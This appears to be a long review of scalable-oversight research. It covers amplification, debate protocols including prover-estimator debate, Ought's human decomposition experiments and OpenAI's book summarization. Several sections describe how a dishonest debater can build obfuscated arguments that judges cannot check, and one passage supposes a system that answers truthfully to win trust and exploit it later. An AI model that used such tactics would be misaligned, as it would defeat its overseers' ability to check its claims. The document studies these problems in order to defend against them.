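Flashes of insight are a similar problem. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that amplification won't produce competitive AI systems if hard problems require such flashes and trees of people can't reproduce them. An unlimited tree could partly solve this by having workers check every short idea, if people can recognize a good idea when they see one. But no real system could check that many ideas, and searching a huge number of them for the one workers like best is the kind of optimization Christiano wanted to avoid.

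In 2020, Christiano described a more general version of the problem, which he called inaccessible information. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can check its predictions against what she says. The model may base those predictions on a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. If developers train the model to answer such questions, they are likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to them.

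In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from learning patterns in data. Amplification and debate are good at checking steps. An experienced physicist who feels that one approach to a problem will get messy is relying on patterns, and may have no steps to check.

One response is to use the tree to check a method's record. "Has this method given true answers in the past?" is an ordinary subquestion, and a good record is a reason to trust a method that nobody can follow. However, a good record doesn't protect against a system that gives true answers to gain trust and exploit it later. To catch such a system, the overseer would need to know what happens inside it, and the overseer can't get that information.

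### Workers who see too little

Christiano argued for strict limits on how much each worker sees, because a person who has to respond to arbitrarily complex material will probably behave badly on some of it. It is easier to make a worker's behavior safe on a short list of permitted inputs.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively about Christiano's proposals, objected that workers who see very little of a task can't use the knowledge and judgment that made them trustworthy. An experienced detective may realize that a witness is lying only after reading the whole statement. If ten experienced detectives each receive one sentence, none of them can use that experience. Writing better questions won't help much if the detective can't say what gave the witness away.

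In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano conceded that limiting what people see removes know-how that they can only use on large inputs, so the tree is no longer universal by his definition. He hoped that a weaker guarantee would be enough. Suppose that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI system to be safe. The system might still cause a chemical accident that you would have foreseen with your actual knowledge, but Christiano thought you should be fairly reassured overall. One reader saw no reason to trust a judgment that ignores some of what you know. Christiano replied that the difficulty came from a flaw in the definition, which he expected to change.

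The objection leaves designers with a trade-off over input size. Larger inputs let workers use more of what they know, but make them easier to manipulate with misleading subanswers and bring factored cognition closer to ordinary thinking by one person.

### How errors add up

Even a good decomposition can fail through ordinary mistakes. If a task requires 100 correct steps, and each step independently has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

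| Steps that must all be right | Each step right 99% of the time | Each step right 99.9% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

One remedy is to take a majority vote among several workers. If three workers each make independent errors on 1 percent of questions, at least two of them are wrong on about 0.03 percent of questions. With a vote at every step, the 100-step task succeeds 97 percent of the time.

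But voting removes only independent errors. Suppose that half of the errors are shared, so that on 0.5 percent of questions every worker makes the same mistake. The 100-step task then comes out right at most about 61 percent of the time, however many voters are added. Amplification is especially exposed to shared errors because its workers are copies of one model. If one copy gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. Rewording the question may help, but not if the model has learned something false.

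The table also applies only if one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. This is true of a proof, but a conclusion drawn from a hundred medical studies may still hold if ten of them are bad. So whether a task can be decomposed depends partly on how much error its answer can tolerate.

### Obfuscated arguments

The errors discussed so far were accidental. Barnes and Christiano found a worse case when they tested debate with people. Debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics question wrong.

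At first, dishonest debaters won with familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The new rules allowed the opponent to question a copy of the debater taken at the moment of the statement. (People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.)

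One tactic survived every change. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and neither debater could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes:

1. The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, and the debater offers a proof that the test works.
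2. The dishonest debater says no, and picks a number X. There is no prime factor below X, the debater claims, and none above it.
3. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. Knowing would mean having made progress towards factoring the number, which nobody is known to have done.
4. The dishonest debater splits each claim into smaller ranges. After ten rounds of halving there are 1,024 ranges, and almost all of them really contain no factor.
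5. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest proof: some step in it must be wrong, though it's hard to say which.

The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly any step in the dishonest one.

A judge might notice that searching for factors looks nothing like a normal proof, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice. But they found a much more general method. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues for "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. With slightly more careful wording, the debater can split both again so that exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, then one of eight,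 and so on. The researchers could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

Honest arguments in those debates were also long. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. They were fragile too, because judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to decide correctly.

Theorists had been more hopeful before this. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate between realistic debaters can be trusted only on problems in the class MA, roughly those where a debater could write out the whole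 argument for the judge to check. Experts can be justifiably 90 percent confident about many things without being able to write out such an argument for a layperson.

Amplification faces the same problem. In the discussion of the result, Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. The person receives plausible subanswers, combines them correctly and still gets a false result. Telling this decomposition apart from a sound one may require expanding the whole tree, which amplification is supposed to make unnecessary. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a person who splits up an unfamiliar problem can easily produce subquestions that are harder than the original.

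### Doubly-efficient debate

A reader of the 2020 result suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts, so that each can look for flaws in the other's. Barnes agreed that this works for arguments short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a theorem based on a similar idea.

Some researchers treat a task as a computation that can consult human judgment at any step. One AI system writes out its reasoning about, say, a legal contract, and a second looks for a bad step. If the second system points to one, a person judges only that step.

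The simplest version of the theorem covers any problem that such a computation can solve in T steps using memory S. The honest system needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge needs time roughly proportional to S log T. The number of questions to people stays constant however long the computation is. The honest system wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" refers to the modest demands on both the honest system and the judge.

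The theorem makes three important assumptions:

- The AI system can write out its reasoning in full, in steps that a person could check.
- Both systems can predict how a person would judge each step, since otherwise the critic couldn't tell which one to point to.
- Human judgment, perhaps with some random variation, is the standard of correctness. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result reduces the effect of random variation, but a mistake that people make consistently counts as the right answer.

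Writing everything out takes the most work of these. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in a form AI systems can follow but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. A chess engine might pick a good move using patterns learned from millions of games, while a full justification for a beginner would have to cover an enormous number of variations. Splitting the short version into smaller questions and following only one path to the bottom avoids writing everything out, but it brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

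### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting and change what the opponent has to do. The opponent no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. A debate goes like this:

1. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
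2. The prover breaks the question into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next question.
5. After several rounds, a person judges the last claim directly.

Each round compares the estimator's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of any mismatch and loses if it predicted wrongly. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

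If an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims and exactly one is false, the estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true and still be certain that one is false. The prover could gain from this only by knowing which one, and it doesn't. If it picks at random, it will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator will be off by about 1 point.

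The weakness is that a dishonest estimator can treat a sound argument in the same way. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator claims that one is false, without saying which. It is completely wrong about the conclusion, but its probability for each subclaim is only 10 percentage points too low, so the honest prover can point only to a small error in any one of them.

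Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion requires ten subanswers to all be correct, ρ is 10. If it depends on whether most studies of a drug are favorable, and two thirds of them are, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

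The theorem on honest provers makes these assumptions:

- The prover can correctly answer every question in the decomposition, apart from a small share of cases.
- The prover can find at least one stable decomposition.
- The number of subclaims per level is small. The theorem's bound on the estimator's cost includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve.

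If these assumptions hold, training that reaches equilibrium produces a prover that answers nearly all questions correctly. At equilibrium, the prover does as well as it can against an estimator that has adapted to it. The guarantee covers average payoffs over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual debate wrong.

Stability also determines how much training is needed. With d rounds, the number of debates before a useful signal appears grows like ρᵈ, compared with qᵈ for simple recursive debate. If five true subclaims support each conclusion and a majority is enough, ρ is 5/3. Over four rounds, ρᵈ is about 8 and qᵈ is 625. If all five must be true, ρ is 5, the same as q, and the advantage disappears. This protocol therefore helps least with the arguments most vulnerable to compounding errors.

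Even without stability, a dishonest prover gains little from false arguments, so the protocol is safe in that sense. But it also rejects true arguments that are unstable. A critic of the paper objected that the 2020 problem had always been to tell sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, and that rejecting both doesn't solve it. The objection seems right for proofs and long chains of reasoning. The result is more useful for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as long as someone can tell whether the pieces are independent.

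The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without supplying a working one. The procedure it describes would need to know the correct answers, so training would have to find the estimator by other means. The estimator would probably need to be about as capable as the prover, since a much stronger prover could find flaws in the probabilities that the estimator would miss.

### Results from 2026

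In July 2026, a revision of the prover-estimator paper corrected an error in its main theorem. The revision defines stability using the probability of each subclaim by itself, instead of its probability given the other subclaims, which the original used. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute an answer, a judge can settle a debate about it by reading at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. One debater writes down the value at every gate, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks that gate. But the proof assumes all-powerful debaters who can always find the mistake, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments.

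Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, removed the second debater for tasks that tolerate errors. If the result stays the same when up to 1 percent of the human answers change, a judge needs only on the order of 100 spot checks to verify it, even if the full task involves millions of answers. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every task, because when the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. They suggest making tasks more tolerant of errors by rewording questions or asking several people, which helps only if the errors aren't shared.

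*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a stronger kind of guarantee than the 2025 theorem. As in earlier debate theory, its protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does. Its guarantees also hold in the worst case.

None of this shows that training will find the honest strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that, for this reason, the theory of scalable oversight should center on learning.

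The theorems also don't show which real tasks have a suitable decomposition. In prover-estimator debate, both AI systems receive a way of breaking down the problem before they start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions are either precise enough for AI systems to settle with computer-checked proofs, or fuzzier but with enough independent evidence to support a stable argument. They leave open how often stable arguments exist in messy, informal debates. A question like whether a transit design will serve a city well could easily fit neither description, because it involves long chains of reasoning that no computer can check.

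## Experiments with people who saw only part of a task

In 2018, while theorists were debating hypothetical trees of workers, Ought began testing decomposition with real people. It gave each person a small piece of a task, hid most of the rest, and checked whether the group could still complete the whole task.

### Why the workers were people

Language models of the time were too weak to serve as the workers. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model released that year, to break estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, into steps. The model's steps matched human-written ones 15 percent of the time. If a tree of such models had given wrong answers, nobody could have told whether the fault lay in the method or in the models.

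People were also worth studying for their own sake, because in iterated amplification a person splits up questions and combines the answers. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal, and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that research on how people interact with oversight methods needn't wait for better machine learning. Some problems with human reasoning may appear only when people discuss difficult questions in ordinary language, which AI systems couldn't yet do. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments in which people play the AI systems as well as the judges. Interface designers use a similar method, called the Wizard of Oz technique, but their users usually don't know that a person is operating the machine.

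Ought (2018) had already described the system it wanted to build, in which each question goes to a workspace where one person can take notes, ask subquestions and write a reply. A different person answers each subquestion in a new workspace, knowing only what the question contains. Nobody spends more than about 15 minutes on a workspace, so nobody can build up an understanding of the problem that never gets written down. People can pass along a long text as a pointer, which the next person can open if needed.

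Ought planned to test the factored cognition hypothesis on tasks that seemed especially hard to split because people appear to do them by slow, unspoken learning. Its examples included puzzles whose solution comes to someone in the shower the next morning, exercises from the middle of a math textbook, and judging whether a politician's statement is true.

By mid-2018, Ought had only tried factored cognition informally, with single users. Someone who works through a whole tree alone remembers the original question while answering every subquestion, so these trials couldn't show how much harder the work gets when each person sees only part of the task. Ought had planned to delay larger experiments until its software could reuse recorded answers, but it decided to run simple tests with a few people before then.

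### Relay: ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought called Relay. Programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. In one of the simpler problems, the solver has to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

The first player read the problem and had ten minutes to write code and make notes in a shared document. A new player, who hadn't seen the work before, then took over the code and notes for another ten minutes. This continued with new players until someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

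Players in Relay could read the whole problem and didn't have to ask subquestions, but a ten-minute limit restricted what each could do. On a hard problem, a player might need all ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes. In that case, the player could contribute only by taking on a self-contained job that an earlier player had prepared.

About 100 programmers worked for about 48 hours in total. Ought counted 281 attempts on 40 problems, and they solved four of the problems.

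Ought estimated that a player working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, solo players might have solved most of the 40 problems in 48 hours. But nobody ran that comparison, and the players' time was divided among many problems. Only 25 of the problems received five or more attempts, so many of the chains ended with less than an hour of work. Some players also couldn't have solved these problems alone.

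The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about counting long numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighboring digits differ by one. The players' program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. A solo programmer could easily have made the same mistake but would have had hours to learn the program, while each relay player had ten minutes to understand the problem, read a fairly long program and find the faulty line.

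One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that recorded everything people had tried but offered no clear next step. Reading a few of them took the player's whole turn. The same player made the most progress on a problem about prime numbers, where someone had already worked out that the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without knowing what it is for, but finding a bug usually requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

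The better players learned to write for whoever came next. They restated the problem more simply, added tests for finished parts, and kept lists of tasks that were ready to start. Most people needed several turns to stop trying to solve the problem themselves, and many took only a few. Relay therefore mainly measured how strangers cope with an unfamiliar way of working, and its four successes don't show how often decomposition works.

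### Mosaic: reading questions answered by a tree

Late in 2018, Ought also tested the tree of questions from its original plan, using a web application called Mosaic. It ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace in all but the last session.

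A person working alone takes 5 to 10 minutes to answer one of these questions. Answering one through the tree took at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted before their hour ran out. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

A slowdown of this size made the experiments very time-consuming. If a ten-minute question takes two hours, a question that takes one person a week could occupy a group for months. The slowdown doesn't count against iterated amplification, because a trained model is supposed to replace most of the tree.

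Ought responded by adding oracles, participants who had all the background information and as much time as they wanted. An oracle directly answered the subquestions that everyone expected to be easy to split, which left the others more time for the doubtful ones. This saves a lot of work, but the experimenters are then assuming part of what they are testing. If they wrongly expect a subquestion to be easy to split, the oracle's answer will hide the failure.

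The 90-second time limit was also a poor way to isolate people. It kept participants from taking in the whole task, but it made them frantic, which probably made the questions harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text could go in and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters, while giving people longer to think.

Even these small groups had trouble coordinating. Each workspace had a time budget that the worker could divide among subquestions, and participants disagreed about whether to use all of it or return what they didn't need. Ought had planned to have a person assign the workspaces, but found this too difficult and wrote software to do it. These problems are little evidence about whether reading comprehension can be decomposed, but anyone testing this had to solve them first.

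Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. It was confident that the participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably, but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem. That suspicion seems right, because the participants already knew how to read and a short passage contains nearly everything needed to answer a question about it.

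### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched its experiments from factored generation to factored evaluation. In factored generation, which Relay and Mosaic had tested, a group produces an answer through decomposition. In factored evaluation, the group judges someone else's answer, and each judge sees only one step. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to "What are the nouns in this sentence?"

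Ought had practical reasons for switching from factored generation to factored evaluation. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability in small steps, provided someone can tell which answers are good. Checking is also often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation also needed enormous trees for any interesting task. Ought had already considered a method close to factored evaluation, in which oracles would answer most of the questions in a tree while an adversary chose which branches to expand, looking for one where decomposition fails.

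Another reason for the change was how a model would eventually learn from the results. A tree that generates answers gives a model examples to imitate, but if the model can't imitate them exactly, it also needs a measure of which imperfect answers are better. A tree that evaluates answers provides that measure, which developers can use as a reward in reinforcement learning. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who headed Ought, described the change as a move from amplification with imitation learning to amplification with reinforcement learning. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had expected many real applications to use reinforcement learning too.

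The new experiments worked like a game:

1. A judge receives a question about a text, such as what the author of an album review thinks of the album. The judge may read at most 650 characters in total, which is much less than the review.
2. Two experts who can read the whole review each offer an answer. One of them is honest. The other is malicious, and tries to write a wrong answer that sounds plausible.
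3. The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. Both experts answer each question.
4. A different judge, who faces the same limits, decides which expert's reply to accept, and may ask further questions to find out.
5. At the end of each branch, a judge has to choose without asking anything.

The experts could lie about anything except what the text said and where, so the judges could rely on quotations.

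In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller used the example of a question about Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The question was whether, according to a Wikipedia article, the plan could have worked. The two answers were that the idea had fundamental problems and that it could have succeeded if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Someone who knows nothing about the project has no way to choose between them.

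The judge asks for arguments and hears that the television program *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. A second judge has to decide how strong this argument is, and learns of a claim that the presenters didn't expect the method to work at full scale. A third judge checks that claim by comparing two quotations from the article. One is about pykrete being bulletproof. The other says the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. The third judge can easily see which quotation is relevant without knowing anything about Project Habakkuk.

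The gap in knowledge between judges and experts was artificial, since any judge could have read the article in a few minutes. This let Ought check the result, because someone who had read the whole text could say which answer was right. But it also made the task easier than the one Ought cared about, because an honest expert can settle many disputes about a Wikipedia article by quoting it. An expert in physics often can't do this, because their knowledge isn't written in any one place.

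By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for reading comprehension.

One difficulty was that the trees were still too large. If every judge asks all six questions, a tree with three levels of questions below the first judge needs 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges. On one real tree, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore and conceded the rest. Trees took much less work to finish this way, but the method depends on the experts being able to tell which branch contains the decisive error. A year later, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are built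 so that nobody can identify that branch.

Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. The participants invented tactics, but many exploited the particular rules of the game or the conventions of album reviews, and wouldn't have helped with a question about medicine or policy. Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on strategies full time. Amplification relies on people knowing how to split up unfamiliar questions, and participants who practised for months, with feedback on whether they had won, didn't find a general way to do it.

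### The movie-review study

Ought's next study used arguments that experts had written in advance. The judges only had to decide whether each step of an argument was sound, and no longer had to think of questions. William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought reported the results in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then made the best case for it, whether or not it was true. A second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals, which could only be quotations.

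The same claim appeared in three versions:

- At depth 0, the judge saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, the judge also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 characters of rebuttals.
- At depth 2, the argument had several subclaims, each supported by its own quotations. One group of judges assumed that the subclaims were true and estimated how likely this made the main claim. Other judges each saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was.

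Ought analyzed 49 of these argument trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 versions had about four steps each. At least four people judged each step, giving 2,722 judgements.

An argument counted as sound only if every step passed. A single weak step was therefore enough to reject the claim, which makes sense if the aim is to catch a false claim that someone has defended well. Ought cared most about avoiding false positives, meaning false claims that the procedure accepts. For each depth, it chose the settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80 percent of the accepted claims true:

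| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The first two rows add up to 51 trees, the number Ought had built, although it otherwise limited its analysis to the 49 trees with enough judgements.)

Accuracy rose with depth, as supporters of factored cognition would hope, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time. Most of the correct verdicts at depth 2 were rejections of false claims, and the judges also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Between depths 1 and 2, the procedure accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths really differed.

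When judges saw only the claim (depth 0) and had to choose between true and false, they were right for 20 of 51 claims. So they couldn't guess the answers from general knowledge about films, and the evidence in the arguments must have helped somewhat.

### How the settings changed the result

Ought combined several people's estimates into one verdict on each step by checking whether a percentile of the estimates exceeded a threshold. It chose both the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. A lower percentile gives more weight to the most skeptical judges. The median treats skeptical and trusting judges alike, while the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate.

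The example below applies three such rules to two invented steps. Four judges give step A probabilities of 20, 70, 90 and 90 percent, and four others give step B 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent.

| Rule | Step A | Step B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st percentile above 29% | 21.5%, fails | 40.3%, passes |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 57.5%, passes | 47.5%, fails |
| Median above 75% | 80%, passes | 55%, fails |

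The first rule rejects step A because one judge doubts it, even though the other three find it convincing. It accepts step B, which no judge finds very convincing or strongly doubts. The other two rules accept step A and reject step B.

Ought reported what happens to the depth-2 trees under these same three rules:

| Rule | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
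| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st percentile above 29% | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| Median above 75% | 55% | 60% | 25% |

With the same arguments and judges, accuracy ranged from 67 percent down to 55 percent. Judges at depth 0 also achieved 55 percent without any argument (using the best settings for that depth). Few combinations of settings gave good results. With only 49 trees, the 69 percent in the main results would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if Ought had fixed the rule in advance. Because Ought searched for the best rule afterwards, the true figure is likely to be lower.

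The rule that used the most skeptical judge's estimate probably did best because the judges were too trusting. Their average estimate was above 50 percent for most steps, including steps supporting claims the experts knew were false. Their estimates for the same step also varied widely. The result depended largely on how Ought combined the judges' answers, although Ought had expected that asking several people would even out occasional mistakes.

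A rule based on the lowest estimate could also reject a sound argument simply because more people judged it, since each additional judge makes it more likely that someone will doubt a step. Ought didn't hold the number of judges per step constant.

### A claim about high-school activists

To see what was going wrong, Ought looked at individual trees using the middle rule, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 percent. This gave 9 false positives and 12 false negatives, or true claims that the procedure rejected. (That is one more error than the 59 percent accuracy implies.)

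One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert defending it had found two good quotations. In one, Ebert describes the activists as rich kids who are angry at their parents. In the other, he says the film turns into "a movie about slumming brats."

Anyone who sees only these words could reasonably conclude that the activists are teenagers, but Ebert was being sarcastic about immature adults in their twenties. Someone who reads the whole review will easily understand this from various remarks, including one that a member of the group has graduated from college.

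The second expert knew that the claim was false and had 200 characters to refute it, but no passage that short refutes it. The remark about the college graduate, for example, covers only one member of the group, and the others could still be at school. In general, according to Ought, a claim like this is more than 60 percent likely to be true given the quotations alone, but less than 10 percent likely given the whole review. A 300-character quotation would have been enough to show that some of these claims were false, but for others the evidence was scattered across the entire review, which could be as long as 5,000 characters.

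This is a small, real example of the problem Wei Dai raised, that workers who see very little can't use the judgment that makes them worth asking. The judges knew how to recognize sarcasm but saw too little of the review to detect it. The opposing expert knew exactly what was wrong, unlike in an obfuscated argument, but had no way to show the judge.

A looser format might have solved the problem. If the second expert could have written "these are adults, and the insults are figurative" and supported each half with its own quotations, other judges could have checked the halves separately. Ought recommended allowing such rebuttals but hadn't tested them. Even with such a rebuttal, the judge would have had to decide whether several weak signs of adulthood outweighed two vivid phrases about kids and brats, a harder task than most steps in the study.

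Other false positives came from the step that combined the subclaims. In one tree, the claim was that Ebert was glad a movie's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The four subclaims were that he emphasized the movie's political statements, emphasized its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the movie was spreading despite the ban.

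None of these subclaims identifies what Ebert was pleased to see spreading. In the review, it was the movie's artistic treatment of history and had nothing to do with the politics. The subclaims still look like strong support, and the judges accepted the conclusion. The second expert couldn't point out the flaw by quoting the review, because it was something missing from the argument. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false positives. This mistake couldn't have occurred in the 2018 puzzles, where a correct set of subanswers guaranteed a correct final answer.

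Judges could reject true claims for a similar reason. A review may describe a film's strange scenes for two paragraphs without calling the film avant-garde, and no short quotation would convey their overall effect. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 false negatives. Ordinary mistakes by the experts who built the trees played a substantial part in 8 of the 12, and in 5 of them it wasn't clear that the claim was true. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable answers to badly written claims.

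### What small human trees can and cannot show

The study had other weaknesses, most of which Ought listed itself. The experts who built the trees worked for Ought, knew what it hoped to find, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so they may have had more context than they were supposed to. Ought asked them to report this and excluded the judgements they flagged. The instructions changed slightly during the study. The judges who combined subclaims also saw more text than the judges at depth 1, which makes the comparison between depths harder to interpret.

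None of the three projects gave the same people the same tasks whole, which would have been the most direct way to measure how much splitting the tasks hurt performance. Relay had only an estimate of how long a solo player would take. The movie-review study compared judges who saw part of an argument with judges who saw none of it. It didn't test how often ordinary participants would have been right after reading the entire review, so nobody knows how many of their mistakes came from seeing too little and how many from careless reading.

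Early on, this was partly deliberate. Stuhlmüller said that the first experiments were meant to give Ought feedback on the setup, and that running them on a large scale any earlier would have been a mistake because the design kept changing from week to week. This was a sensible way to start, but as a result, the thousands of hours people put in produced only one study with clear measures of success.

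Defenders of factored cognition add that nobody expected a small group of people to solve hard problems this way. Iterated amplification is meant to imitate a tree of perhaps 10³⁰ workers. Reasoning on that scale might be very different from a few people passing notes, and could include methods that would be far too wasteful for a small group, such as trying every possible way to split a question.

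Ought had said much the same before it ran any experiments. In its 2018 plan, Ought accepted procedures that needed a great deal of work because it intended to automate them. Relay and Mosaic had none of that automation. Ought also chose tasks on which success would be impressive, but failure on them wouldn't necessarily be strong evidence against factored cognition.

The defence works well for Relay and Mosaic, where the groups mostly ran out of time. It works less well for the movie reviews. Those trees were tiny, but the problem arose within single steps, where judges disagreed about whether four short statements support a fifth, and a huge tree would consist of steps like these. Supporters can reply that a larger tree would make each step simpler, and Ought did recommend smaller steps. But someone still has to work out how to divide up the evidence about the activists' age, and the experts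 who tried often failed, even though they had read the entire review.

If judges who saw one step at a time had reliably caught skilled liars, even with a small tree, that would have been good evidence that people can supervise experts who know more than they do. The experiments didn't produce that evidence, but they were too small and too varied to show that such supervision is impossible.

In 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the task was too complex or the method didn't work. Their findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on assumptions about the task.

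Ought had ended the factored evaluation experiments by the end of 2019, before anyone tried the deeper trees proposed in the January report (Ought, 2020). In October 2020, Ought still called factored cognition and factored evaluation "yet unproven" (Ought, 2020). Ought went on to build a research assistant, Elicit, which Stuhlmüller later described as a continuation of this work with language models in place of the human participants.

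## Summarizing whole books with human feedback

Ought's trees of questions were slow because people did all the work. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that wrote well enough to take over many small tasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried decomposition on a much larger task by training GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. Christiano and Jan Leike, lead authors of the 2018 papers on iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, managed the team. In its announcement of the paper, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI calls the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques.

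Novels suited the purpose because people can judge a summary of one, though slowly. OpenAI's labelers, who were paid to write and rate summaries, took more than 12 hours on average to read a book. At that speed they couldn't supply the tens of thousands of judgments that training required, but they could read a few dozen books for a final test. The researchers could therefore train on judgments of small pieces and then check how good the summaries of whole books were.

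### The tree of summaries

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. A token is a short piece of text, and 2,048 of them come to about 1,500 words, while the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. The researchers therefore divided the work by a fixed rule:

1. A program cuts the book into sections of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter breaks or blank lines.
2. The model summarizes each section in at most 128 tokens.
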